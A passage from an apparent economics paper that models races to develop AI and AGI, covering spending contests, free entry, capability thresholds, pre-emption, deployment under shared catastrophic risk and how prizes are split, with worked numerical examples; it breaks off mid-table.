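Suppose that a team's chance of winning is ax/(b + X), where X is again total spending, a is the highest chance the team's technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. Its expected winnings cover its spending as long as aV/(b + X) is at least 1, which means that total spending is at most aV − b. A team that only wants to win will keep adding money until the total reaches that limit.

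If the prize is $100 billion, b is $10 billion for both teams, and a is 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.5 for the weaker one, their limits are $50 billion and $40 billion. The stronger team spends $50 billion, and the weaker one stays out because it would lose money on any amount it spent. With any number of teams, only the one with the highest limit takes part. Several can compete only if their limits are exactly equal.

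This suggests that a race for AGI will have few participants, which might make it easier to supervise. The race could still be expensive. Even with no active rival, the stronger team spends $50 billion for a 50 percent chance of winning $100 billion, so its expected profit is zero. If it had wanted profit and faced no rival, it would have spent about $14.5 billion and expected to earn $21 billion.

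But the prediction depends on the teams' goals. If the stronger team maximizes profit while the weaker one still only wants to win, both take part. The weaker team spends about $31.7 billion and the stronger one $8.3 billion. The stronger team's expected profit is only $1.7 billion, so a single rival that doesn't care about profit can eliminate nearly all of a profit-maximizing firm's profit.

When all the firms want profit, a weaker rival can stay in the race despite a large disadvantage. Corchón shows that in a Tullock contest where two firms have the same costs, a third stays out only if its costs are at least twice as high. When the teams only want to win, a slight disadvantage is enough to exclude one. So if several unequal developers are in the same race, that is some evidence that they are not all spending up to the break-even point, though they might instead disagree about their chances.

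### Free entry

So far, the number of firms has been fixed. If firms can enter freely, they join until expected profit falls to zero, which adds a second source of waste.

In a Tullock contest for a prize V, with chances of winning proportional to spending, each of N firms expects a profit of V/N². If the prize is $100 billion and each firm could earn $1 billion elsewhere, Corchón's formula gives 10 entrants. Together they spend $90 billion and forgo $10 billion in other earnings, for a total equal to the entire prize.

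In Loury's race, if returns diminish from the first dollar, another small laboratory can always make some profit, and profit reaches zero only with infinitely many firms. Entry stops at a finite number if laboratories need a certain size to be productive. An entry fee has a similar effect. If each firm in the $100 billion race has to pay $5 billion before it has any chance of success, eight firms enter. Each expects to make about $5.3 billion before the fee, and a ninth firm would reduce that to $4.7 billion.

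The eighth firm pays $5 billion to enter and makes $5.3 billion before that fee, but its entry raises the group's combined profit, before fees, by only about $0.4 billion. The other $4.9 billion is business stealing, or profit taken from the other firms.

A single owner would open three laboratories and make $27.6 billion after fees. Three separate firms racing each other would together make $23.4 billion, and the eight that enter freely together make $2.2 billion. In this example, then, excess entry reduces total profit by about five times as much as overspending by a fixed number of firms. Spending per firm is a poor guide to this loss, because each of the eight firms spends about $4.3 billion apart from the fee, close to the $4.1 billion the single owner would spend on each laboratory.

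## What a capability threshold adds to the value of investing

A common explanation for high AI spending is that the payoff will jump once a developer crosses a capability threshold. A large enough jump would justify heavy spending even by a sole owner of AI, so a threshold causes overinvestment only if it widens the gap between the Nash and cooperative levels. To check this, we first need to know what the threshold is worth to an investor without rivals.

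### One investor and a possible jump

Wachter and Wachter give a formula for this value. Their model treats the AI sector as one investor, which has to buy next year's capital before it knows whether AI productivity will jump. The jump has probability p and size ξ, measured in logs, so it multiplies productivity by e^ξ. Output equals productivity^(1−a) × capital^a, where a is capital's share of income. A jump therefore multiplies the output of one more dollar of capital by e^((1−a)ξ). Averaging over the two outcomes gives

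Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p e^((1−a)ξ).

If a jump is impossible, Ω is 1. The investor buys capital until the expected output of the last dollar equals its yearly cost of 40 cents, which is 15 cents for the return investors require plus 25 cents for depreciation. A higher Ω raises expected output, so the investor buys more. The best capital stock is proportional to Ω^(1/(1−a)).

Wachter and Wachter set a at 1/3 and infer from investment data that ξ is about 0.99. With these values, a jump multiplies productivity by 2.7 and the output from an extra dollar of capital by 1.93.

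| Chance of a jump next year | Ω | Best capital stock ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.91 |
| 25% | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 2.97 |

An even chance of a jump raises the optimal capital stock by 78 percent, or about $1.3 trillion. Only next year's chance matters here, because the investor can adjust its capital freely every year. If data centers take several years to build, the chances in later years matter too.

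The investor may regret the purchase. In one of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, no jump occurs during two years with an even chance of one, and the yearly chance then drops to 4 percent. The sector is left with about $1.2 trillion more capital than is now optimal. Buying that capital was still the best choice given what the investor knew at the time, so the excess is not a sign of overinvestment. Competition did not cause it either, because the model has only one investor. The model's overinvestment ratio is therefore 1 for any value of p.

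Losses can also be common without a threshold. In *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026), the payoff rises exponentially with an AI model's skill. Under a wide range of assumptions, each firm invests as much as it can afford, and most lose money. The paper treats competition to stay ahead, which network effects intensify, as a separate cause of overinvestment.

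In Wachter and Wachter's model, capital is worth more only because it will already be in place if the jump comes. Buying it does not make the jump more likely. AI developers, however, also hope that their spending will take them past the threshold. A cooperating group would value that chance too, but would not care which member crossed the threshold.

### Rivals with independent luck

Suppose N firms each have one chance to cross the threshold. A firm that spends x crosses with probability q(x), independently of the others. Only one firm can receive the prize V, so if several cross, they draw lots for it.

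When the firms spend equal amounts, each has an equal share of the chance that anyone crosses, so each wins with probability [1 − (1 − q)^N]/N. Dividing this by q gives the chance that a firm wins if it crosses. That chance depends only on the firm's rivals, so one more dollar, which raises the firm's own chance of crossing by q′, earns it

V q′ [1 − (1 − q)^N] / (Nq).

For the group, a crossing adds something only if nobody else crosses. The same dollar therefore adds V q′ (1 − q)^(N−1) to combined winnings. Dividing one by the other gives the marginal-return ratio:

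[1 − (1 − q)^N] / [N q (1 − q)^(N−1)].

The numerator is the chance that at least one firm crosses the threshold, and the denominator is the chance that exactly one does. The ratio exceeds 1 only because more than one firm might cross.

| Firms | Each firm's chance of crossing | Chance that a firm wins if it crosses | Chance that it is the only one to cross | Marginal-return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
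| 2 | 10% | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5% | 90% | 81% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 38% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 30% | 55% | 24% | 2.3 |

In the last row, if an extra dollar earns the firm that spends it $1.00, only 43 cents of that adds to the firms' combined winnings. Those 43 cents are the option value of the threshold, which a cooperating group would also count. The other 57 cents are business stealing, because they come from cases in which another firm would have crossed the threshold anyway.

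For small q, the ratio is roughly 1 + (N − 1)q/2, so business stealing depends on the expected number of rivals that cross, (N − 1)q. If there are only a few firms, a threshold they are unlikely to cross causes little overinvestment. But if 20 firms each have a 5 percent chance, a firm that crosses will often find that a rival has crossed too.

The prize V cancels out of the ratio, so a prize of $1 trillion gives the same ratio as a prize of $1 billion if the firms' chances of crossing are the same in both cases. A larger prize raises the ratio indirectly, because it leads firms to spend more, which makes crossings more likely.

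Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, trace this kind of gap to each competitor's wish to be the one who solves a problem, when society only wants it solved. In their model, two firms produce results of varying quality, and the better result earns the whole reward. If one firm's result is worth $100 billion and the other's $90 billion, the winner receives $100 billion but adds only $10 billion beyond the other firm's result. They prove that the firms spend too much when their luck is independent. They compare the firms' spending with what a social planner would choose, which is the cooperative level because they assume that the winner receives the full social value of its result.

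To measure the overspending, suppose two firms compete for a $100 billion prize, and each firm that spends x billion dollars has a chance q = k√x of crossing the threshold, where a higher k means an easier threshold. Cooperative spending satisfies 100q′(1 − q) = 1, and Nash spending satisfies 100q′(1 − q/2) = 1.

| k | Cooperative spending per firm ($ billion) | Nash spending per firm ($ billion) | Each firm's chance of crossing at the Nash level | Overinvestment ratio | Combined profit lost by racing |
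|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2% | 1.02 | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 40% | 1.44 | 4% |
| 0.14 | 12.5 | 22.1 | 66% | 1.77 | 11% |

If k rose slightly further, to 0.15, a single owner would close one laboratory and spend about $44 billion on the other, which would then be certain to cross the threshold. The second laboratory is only a backup, so it loses its value as the first becomes more reliable.

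In this model, "remote" has to mean unlikely over the whole period in which crossing the threshold still counts. Five firms that each have a 2 percent chance in a single year have a marginal-return ratio of 1.04. Over 20 years, a 2 percent yearly chance compounds to about 33 percent, and the ratio rises to 2.6 if the firms decide only once and do not discount the future. Loury's formula, with the same yearly chance and a discount rate of 10 percent, gives 1.8. His ratio is lower because distant wins count for less and because the group also benefits from crossing sooner. In both calculations, a low chance this year does not imply that the race causes little overinvestment.

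### A threshold that everyone can reach at the same cost

Now suppose that crossing involves no luck, and a firm crosses if and only if it spends at least $60 billion. Two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, and they again draw lots for it if both cross. Spending more than $60 billion gains nothing, so this is not an all-pay auction. If the two firms cooperated, they would fund one project and make $40 billion together, because a second project would cost another $60 billion and add nothing.

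When the firms decide separately, the symmetric equilibrium is random. A firm that funds the project wins $100 billion if its rival stays out and $50 billion on average if its rival funds one too. If the rival does so with probability f, the firm breaks even when

100(1 − f) + 50f = 60,

which gives f = 0.8. Finding f by making the two options equally good is the payoff-equating method, which Rasmusen (2005) explains in a game theory textbook before applying random strategies to a patent race.

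Together the firms spend an average of 2 × 0.8 × $60 billion, or $96 billion, compared with $60 billion under cooperation, so the overinvestment ratio is 1.6. Their expected profit is zero. Both firms fund a project 64 percent of the time and together lose $20 billion. Only one firm does so 32 percent of the time, and it makes $40 billion. In the remaining 4 percent of cases, neither firm crosses the threshold. Of the $40 billion in average profit that the firms give up by not cooperating, $38.4 billion goes on duplicate projects and $1.6 billion is lost because the prize sometimes goes unclaimed.

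*Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) describes this as a general drawback of decentralization, or leaving firms to decide for themselves whether to invest. Decentralization has an advantage when outsiders don't know which firms have low costs, because a low-cost firm may come forward. It loses that advantage if every firm has the same known cost. Bolton and Farrell conclude that decentralization is undesirable when a problem is urgent and firms have little private information.

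Changing the cost of the project changes the result a great deal. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Cost of crossing | Chance that each firm funds a project | Expected total spending | Overinvestment ratio | Chance that nobody crosses | Combined profit: cooperative / Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 80 | 2.0 | 0% | 60 / 20 |
| 60 | 80% | 96 | 1.6 | 4% | 40 / 0 |
| 75 | 50% | 75 | 1.0 | 25% | 25 / 0 |
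| 90 | 20% | 36 | 0.4 | 64% | 10 / 0 |

When crossing the threshold costs $75 billion, the firms spend the cooperative amount on average but still make no profit on average, because they sometimes fund two projects and sometimes none. At $90 billion, their average spending is well below the cooperative level.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large AI firm (the best choice whatever the others do), because falling behind threatens the firm's existence while overinvesting costs only money. In the table, however, funding a project is dominant only when it costs less than half the prize. If a project costs $60 billion, a firm that expects its rival to invest does better by staying out.

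Goswami's point about survival can change this if a firm also loses some of its existing profits when its rival wins. With a cost of $60 billion, funding a project becomes dominant once that loss exceeds $20 billion, because a firm that stays out is certain to suffer the loss, while a firm that goes ahead suffers it only half the time. The argument therefore depends on how much existing profit a losing firm would forfeit, and a large prize alone does not establish it.

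Even without such losses, the $60 billion game has two other equilibria, neither with any excess spending. In each, both firms expect one particular firm to fund the project, so that firm makes $40 billion and the other does best by staying out. The excess in the random equilibrium arises because neither firm knows what the other will do. Adding rivals can reduce total spending in that equilibrium. With five firms instead of two, each funds a project only 26 percent of the time, expected total spending falls from $96 billion to $78 billion, and the chance that nobody crosses the threshold rises from 4 to 22 percent.

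This result can hold even if the firms don't know the exact cost of crossing the threshold. Suppose they know only that the cost is the same for both and equally likely to be any amount up to $60 billion, and they must commit their money at the start. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm still spends $60 billion with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The second project is useless because both firms face the same threshold, so whichever spends more will cross if either does.

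### Between independent and common thresholds

AI developers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If two firms each have a 10 percent chance of crossing and their luck is independent, the ratio is only 1.06. Suppose instead that when one firm crosses, the other has a 50 percent chance of crossing too. A firm that crosses is then the only one to cross 50 percent of the time, and it wins 75 percent of the time. If the crossings that an extra dollar buys follow the same pattern, the ratio is 0.75/0.50, or 1.5. Overinvestment can therefore be substantial even when the threshold is remote, if the firms tend to reach it together.

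Firms partly choose how similar they are. Dasgupta and Maskin found that competing firms choose research projects that are too much alike. If one firm tries something different, it is more likely that one of the two will succeed when the other fails. This helps the group, but the firm does not fully count the benefit because some of it goes to the rival.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer similarity for its own sake. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the problem arises because unusual projects cost more or, in another version, are less likely to work. Without these disadvantages, the firms in their model would choose projects as different as possible, and so would a planner.

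Firms can also crowd into the same problem. In a model by Squintani and a co-author (2021), competing firms put too many resources into the research problems with the highest returns and take up those problems too soon. If an AI capability threshold is the most valuable problem, part of the excess spent on it may be money that firms should have spent on other research. Their total research budgets could be about right even though they overinvest in the threshold.

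All these cases assume that the prize still has value when several firms cross the threshold. Sah and Stiglitz consider the opposite case, in which two successful firms compete on price until neither earns anything from the innovation. A project then pays off only if every other project fails, and only then would it add anything for a single owner of all the projects. The number of projects in their model therefore does not depend on the number of firms.

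But competing firms earn less than a single owner. Suppose two projects each have a 30 percent chance of success. A single owner of both collects the prize 51 percent of the time. Two separate firms collect it only 42 percent of the time, because in the other 9 percent both succeed and compete on price, so customers get the benefit. Low profits in a race therefore don't prove overspending. In the $60 billion game, this price competition lowers each firm's chance of funding a project from 80 to 40 percent, and expected total spending drops to $48 billion, less than a single owner would spend.

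### Adding ordinary revenue

The races so far leave out the ordinary revenue that data centers earn whether or not anyone crosses the capability threshold. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a developer with no rivals whose revenue rises smoothly with the quality of its AI model. Each customer starts buying once the model is good enough for their purposes. Because these individual thresholds differ, together they produce a smooth demand curve.

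Even this firm may want to expand quickly. The research group Epoch AI reports that the computing used for training grows about fivefold a year. Under Hao and Merrill's default assumption about demand, the profit-maximizing growth rate is at most about 4.1-fold, so they judge the actual pace too fast. But if the price customers will pay rises nearly in proportion to quality, fivefold growth can be optimal. Fast growth alone therefore does not show that firms are racing or that they expect a threshold.

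At any given level of spending, ordinary revenue lowers the marginal-return ratio. For the five firms that each have a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the ratio is 2.3 if everything the last dollar earns comes from the threshold. It falls to 1.4 if half comes from ordinary revenue, and to 1.13 if four fifths does. These figures assume that the ordinary revenue comes from new business. Revenue that a firm gains by taking customers from its rivals is also business stealing, so it doesn't lower the ratio in the same way.

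The extra revenue has a less simple effect on the overinvestment ratio, because it also changes how much firms spend. The next table adds ordinary revenue to the two-firm race where the chance of crossing the threshold is 0.1√x. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Ordinary revenue | Cooperative spending per firm | Nash spending per firm | Overinvestment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 16.0 | 1.44 |
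| Existing customers justify another $50 billion of equipment, which does not help reach the threshold | 61.1 | 66.0 | 1.08 |
| Each doubling of spending adds $10 billion | 26.9 | 35.3 | 1.31 |
| Every dollar spent earns back 25 cents | 16.0 | 25.0 | 1.56 |

The ratio falls most when ordinary customers need separate equipment, because the race then affects only a small part of total spending. It also falls when the same equipment serves both purposes and ordinary revenue levels off quickly. But a steady 25 cents of ordinary revenue per dollar spent raises the ratio, because it works like a discount on the cost of racing. The firms spend more, so each is more likely to cross the threshold and both succeed more often. Ordinary revenue reduces the excess as a share of total spending mainly when it stops growing before the firms have spent all they would on the race.

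### When a threshold drives overinvestment

Suppose that news from a laboratory makes a remote threshold look reachable, raising k in the two-firm race without ordinary revenue from 0.02 to 0.10. Each firm's Nash spending rises from about $1 billion to $16 billion. About two thirds of that increase would also happen if the firms cooperated, although most people would probably call it a race. If more good news then raises k from 0.10 to 0.14, Nash spending rises by only another $6 billion per firm, but more than three quarters of that increase is due to rivalry. Once a crossing is likely, extra effort adds less to the firms' joint payoff, but each firm still wants to be the one that wins.

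The claim that a threshold drives overinvestment is therefore strongest when several firms are likely to cross it, one of them can still keep most of the prize, and the threshold accounts for much of the return on the last dollar spent. The claim fails if the firms are few, their luck is independent, and a crossing is unlikely over the whole race. It also fails if the firms know which of them will go ahead, if successful rivals would compete the prize away, or if reaching a common threshold costs so much that each firm usually stays out.

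## When firms wait, pre-empt each other or drop out

In the races described so far, every firm that takes part starts investing immediately and chooses only how much to spend. But a firm can put off a data center or a research program until it knows more, and how long it can safely wait depends on its rivals. Competition usually makes firms invest earlier than they would if they cooperated, though under some conditions it makes them invest later. Once firms can see who is ahead, some may drop out.

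### The option to wait

Suppose a firm can spend $10 billion on a project that it could never resell. The project is worth $11 billion today, and its value rises and falls unpredictably, with no trend. Investing today would earn $1 billion. If the firm waits, it can still invest if the value rises, and it avoids a loss if the value falls. This right to decide later is called the *option to wait*, and the firm gives it up by investing. The option to wait is a reason to delay, so it works against the option value of a capability threshold, which is a reason to invest sooner.

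Dixit and Pindyck set out the standard rule in their 1994 textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm should invest only when the project's value reaches a certain multiple of its cost, which is

β / (β − 1).

If the project's value has no trend, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the discount rate and σ is the *volatility*, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in value. With r at 10 percent and σ at about 32 percent (so σ² is 0.1), β and the multiple are both 2. The firm should wait until the project is worth $20 billion. At today's $11 billion, the right to invest later is worth about $3 billion, three times what the firm would earn by investing now.

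McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, ran simulations and found that under quite ordinary assumptions it can be best to wait until benefits are twice the cost. More uncertainty raises this multiple, to 5 at a volatility of 80 percent.

The rule assumes that a firm can wait without losing the opportunity. If a rival could take the whole project by moving first, each firm would plan to invest just before the other, and their planned dates would get earlier until the project was worth barely more than $10 billion and the multiple had fallen from 2 to about 1. Investing earlier than one would otherwise choose, to stop a rival from being first, is called *pre-emption*. The multiple also falls close to 1 when many firms can add capacity to the same market.

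Fudenberg and Tirole worked out in 1985 how early the first firm invests if the second still gets something. It invests at the moment when leading and following are worth the same. If leading were worth more, the other firm would invest slightly sooner. The first firm therefore ends up no better off than the second, because moving early uses up the whole advantage of leading.

### Waiting for fear of starting a race

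*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) combines the option to wait with Loury's patent race. Each of two firms can open one laboratory at a fixed cost, but the value of the prize now changes unpredictably. That value starts too low to be worth pursuing, so each firm must decide how high it has to rise before opening its laboratory.

The table applies Weeds's formulas to a laboratory that costs $10 billion and has an arrival rate of 20 percent a year, again with a discount rate of 10 percent. The entries are the prize values, in billions of dollars, at which laboratories open.

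| | Volatility 32% | Volatility 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 30 | 75 |
| Two cooperating firms: first laboratory | 30 | 83 |
| Two cooperating firms: second laboratory | 113 | 202 |
| Two firms deciding separately: first laboratory | 17 | 125 |
| Two firms deciding separately: second laboratory | 38 | 125 |

At the lower volatility, pre-emption works as Fudenberg and Tirole described. One firm opens its laboratory when the prize is worth $17 billion, even though its claim on the prize is then worth only 5 percent more than the laboratory cost. The other follows at $38 billion. Cooperating firms would open the first laboratory at $30 billion and wait until $113 billion to open the second, because for them it only brings the prize forward. By acting separately, the firms lose about 71 percent of what the opportunity would be worth to them together.

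At the higher volatility, the firms wait *longer* than they would if they cooperated, because opening a laboratory also changes what the rival does. Once one laboratory is running, the other firm could lose the prize by waiting, so its option to wait loses value and it follows sooner. A firm that expects this quick response may decide not to start the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody tries to break away. Both firms wait until the prize is worth $125 billion, then open their laboratories together.

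The overinvestment ratio is of little use for judging such a race unless one knows when it was measured. The first time the prize rises from $83 billion to $125 billion, cooperating firms would have one laboratory and competing firms have none, so the ratio is zero. From $125 billion to $202 billion, the ratio is 2. The firms lose only about 3 percent of what they could have had because of the delay, so the total harm is small.

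One firm will pre-empt the other if, at some value of the prize, it would gain more by starting alone than by waiting for the best joint date. Otherwise, both wait. In Weeds's numerical results, joint waiting becomes more likely when the value of the prize is more volatile, when each laboratory's arrival rate is lower, and when the discount rate is higher (with the prize's growth rate raised by the same amount). In the example above, the firms switch from pre-emption to joint waiting at a volatility of about 60 percent.

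Even then, joint waiting is not the only equilibrium. In another equilibrium of the 80 percent case, one firm opens its laboratory at $28 billion and the other at $67 billion, which costs the firms about a third of the opportunity's value. Weeds sets this equilibrium aside because both firms do better by waiting. That seems reasonable if each firm trusts the other to see this, but a firm that expects its rival to invest early has good reason to invest first. Other models allow less waiting. In Grenadier's 1996 model of real estate, as Weeds describes it, developers build at the same time only if demand is already high at the start.

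Today's AI spending might be what follows a period of joint waiting, though it is hard to see as joint waiting itself. In Weeds's model, both firms hold back for a long time and then suddenly invest. An outsider could mistake that burst of investment for pre-emption.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Waiting usually protects a firm from its own mistakes, but not from a rival's mistake if the damage reaches everyone. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this exposure can lead rational players to deploy a dangerous technology at an expected loss.

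In Tan's model, two countries are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability p the system is safe, and the country that deployed first receives V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D, whichever of them caused it. If the second country gets no part of the prize, the expected payoffs are

- for the country that deploys: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other country: −(1 − p)D.

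Setting the two equal gives the *pre-emption threshold*, the value of V above which a country would rather deploy than let the other do so:

V = I / p.

The catastrophe has dropped out, because its expected cost is the same on both sides. The *survival threshold* is the value above which deploying has a positive expected payoff:

V = [I + (1 − p)D] / p.

This threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a country deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if the other country deploys.

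Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and is safe with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe would cost each country $1 trillion. The pre-emption threshold is then $125 billion and the survival threshold is $375 billion. If the prize is worth $250 billion, a country that deploys expects to lose $100 billion, while a country that lets its rival deploy expects to lose $200 billion. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the survival threshold to $625 billion but leaves the pre-emption threshold at $125 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region between the two thresholds without deterring either country from pre-empting the other.

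Tan also lets safety improve with time, so that p = 1 − e^(−λt) after t years of safety research. If λ is 0.4, p is about 0.8 after four years. Two more years would raise it to 0.91, and the same $250 billion prize would then bring the deploying country an expected gain of about $37 billion. In this example, the race leads the country to deploy at an expected loss when waiting two more years would have made deployment worthwhile.

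Tan's "social planner" adds up the two countries' payoffs and would deploy only when the prize reached $625 billion. This is the cooperative threshold because the planner counts only those two countries. A planner who also counted bystanders might choose a different threshold. Tan's other two thresholds are break-even points that don't include an option to wait, so a country with no rival and an uncertain prize would probably wait for a prize above $375 billion.

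If the second country keeps a share S of the prize, the suicide region exists only when D is greater than IS/[(1 − 2S)(1 − p)]. (Tan's second proposition gives a different condition, which does not follow from the model's thresholds.) With S at 10 percent and the other numbers as before, the region exists only when the catastrophe would cost each country more than $62.5 billion, so a small share does not remove the problem.

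The argument depends heavily on what each country expects the other to do. At a prize of $250 billion, both countries would get zero if neither deployed. A country that expects its rival to hold back would lose $100 billion by deploying, so it should hold back too. Deploying is the better choice only if the rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends the assumption that it will by arguing that the race is already underway and the rival's acceleration is the default. But if each side can see the other stop, and stopping ends the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country may be able to stop first and expect the other to follow.

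The cancellation also requires both countries to suffer the same loss whoever deploys. Suppose instead that a catastrophe costs the country that deploys D₁ and the other country D₂. The pre-emption threshold becomes

V = [I + (1 − p)(D₁ − D₂)] / p.

Only the difference between the losses matters, but it can matter a great deal. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Loss to the one that deploys | Loss to the other | Pre-emption threshold | Survival threshold |
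|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 225 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 375 | 375 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 25 | 275 |

The first row fits human extinction, where it makes no difference who was responsible. Smaller disasters probably fall in the second or third row, at least for companies, because lawsuits and lost customers would hit the responsible developer hardest. In the third row, the suicide region disappears. The last row could apply to a company that can limit its losses by going bankrupt, leaving others to bear the rest, and would therefore deploy for almost any prize. Tan acknowledges that equal losses are an assumption and leaves unequal ones to later work, but does consider a liability that only the deploying country pays. Setting it at 2D would raise the pre-emption threshold to the cooperative $625 billion. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral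 if D is the cost of global ruin, though smaller amounts would still raise the threshold.

Beliefs about safety can also undo the cancellation. If a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, its pre-emption threshold falls from $125 billion to $62.5 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the threshold falls to zero. The more a country fears the catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy before a rival whose system it considers less safe. Tan calls this the saviour premium, but does not discuss the opposite case. If a country thinks its rival's system is 5 percentage points safer than its own, its threshold rises to $187.5 billion at the original catastrophe cost.

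### When progress accumulates

In Loury's and Weeds's models, past research does not help a firm. When progress accumulates, firms can be ahead or behind, and this changes how hard they compete.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper, models two firms that each pay a fixed cost per year for as long as they do research. As a firm gains experience, it becomes more likely to make the discovery in a given year. One firm could make a profit alone, but both would lose money if both stayed in until the discovery. The paper proves that the firm that started later drops out at once, however small its rival's head start.

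The proof works backward from a later stage of the race. If both firms stayed in, each would eventually have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile, even against a rival. The firm with the head start would reach that point first, and the other would then have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter does better to quit before spending anything. It quits even though discovery is random and its chance of winning might be almost as good as the leader's. To stay in, it would need some chance of becoming the favorite.

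A follower may stay in the race if it has a chance to leap ahead. In the paper's second model, research has two stages, and a firm that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish it first. The firm that was ahead may then drop out. Delays in information can also keep the race going, because a follower that works harder in secret can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower again quits at the start.

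In the paper's head-start and two-stage models, a firm can only do research or stop. In a 1987 paper, Harris and Vickers let firms choose how hard to work in each stage. In this and similar models, Doraszelski writes, the follower works less than the leader, so the gap tends to grow. Competition is fiercest when the firms are level, because whoever pulls ahead has nearly won.

For example, suppose two firms compete for a $100 billion prize that requires two breakthroughs, one after the other. The firms pay as they go, watch each other's progress, and adjust their spending. A firm that spends $x billion a year has an arrival rate of 0.0775√x for each breakthrough, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

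| Position | Nash spending per year ($ billion) | Cooperative spending per year ($ billion) | Overinvestment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need two breakthroughs | 1.5 each | 1.0 each | 1.5 |
| One firm is a breakthrough ahead | 5.2 and 0.8 | 4.4 and 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Both need one breakthrough | 8.3 each | 2.8 each | 2.9 |

When one firm moves ahead, the other cuts its spending by about half. The trailing firm has only a 28 percent chance of catching up before the leader wins. If it does catch up, its spending rises tenfold, the former leader also spends more than before, and total spending nearly triples.

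In other models, the laggard works harder. In Doraszelski's model, a firm's accumulated knowledge can produce the discovery without further effort. The more a firm knows, the more it can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Competition need not be fiercest when the firms are level. Doraszelski points to the race to sequence the human genome. After Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the Human Genome Project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but Celera, the underdog at the start, beat it with a draft of the genome in 2000. The leader spends more in models where past progress brings a firm to a stage at which effort yields more, but can relax in models where past progress substitutes for effort.

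*Strategic Acquisitions and Investments in a Duopoly Patent Race under Uncertainty*, by Kyle and Meng, simulates a race between a large and a small firm whose remaining costs change unpredictably as they work. A firm that is well ahead doesn't invest as soon as the project breaks even, because it has no close rival and can still wait. When head-to-head competition is about to begin, the large firm may buy the small one to avoid it. After a complete takeover, one owner decides for both firms, so spending returns to the cooperative level.

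A race stays expensive for longer when a lead is easily lost. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* compares rules for deciding who wins a series of battles. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain number of wins ahead, the player who falls behind gives up long before the end. Total spending stays well below the value of the prize, however large the required lead. But if a player must win many battles in a row, one loss wipes out all their progress, so neither side gives up and total spending can come close to the full value of the prize. AI development would resemble the second contest if new methods regularly made old advantages worthless.

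People may also stay in longer than these models predict. In an experiment reported in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players bid less in the second stage when one of them had a large head start, but those who had already spent more were less likely to drop out.

All of this makes an average overinvestment ratio harder to interpret, although the average may change little. In the two-breakthrough race, the competing firms together spend an average of $5.1 billion a year, compared with $3.3 billion if they cooperate, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio is about 1.5 in a race for the same prize that needs only one, harder breakthrough, chosen so that cooperating firms would again take about 12 years on average. Dividing the race into steps therefore barely changes the average, but it makes the ratio vary from 1.3, when one firm is ahead, to 2.9, when both are level near the end. Applying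 the ratio from a close finish to the whole race would greatly overstate the excess spending, while using the ratio from a period when one firm is ahead would miss much of it.

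## How much the losers keep, and whether the AI prize is winner-take-all

In most of the races described so far, the winner takes everything, but an AI developer that comes second may still have a good product to sell. North and South stopped overspending when the loser received a third as much as the winner. In a race that lasts for years, the loser's share needed to stop overspending depends on the firms' arrival rates and the discount rate.

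### The share at which the excess disappears

Return to the race with up-front payment, but suppose that when somebody wins, the winner receives W and each loser receives L. Firm i's expected profit is now

[W hᵢ + L(H − hᵢ)] / (r + H) − xᵢ.

The same steps as before give the Nash condition:

h′ [rW + (N − 1)h(W − L)] / (r + Nh)² = 1.

Together the firms receive W + (N − 1)L whoever wins, so the cooperative condition is

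h′ [rW + (N − 1)rL] / (r + Nh)² = 1.

Firms overinvest if, at the cooperative level, the Nash bracket is larger than the cooperative one. Both contain rW, and N − 1 multiplies everything else, so what remains is h(W − L) > rL, or

L/W < h / (r + h).

The left side is the loser's share, and h is one firm's arrival rate at the cooperative level. A firm that speeds up lowers each rival's chance of winning W instead of L, which is business stealing, but it also brings forward the day when the rival collects L. The firm ignores both effects, and at the critical share they cancel. Since they cancel for each rival separately, the number of rivals matters only through h.

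In the $100 billion race with two firms, h is 5 percent and the discount rate is 10 percent, so the critical share is one third. The table keeps the total prize at $100 billion and changes how the firms divide it. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Winner / loser | Nash spending per firm | Overinvestment ratio | Average wait (years) | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 / −10 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 34.4 |
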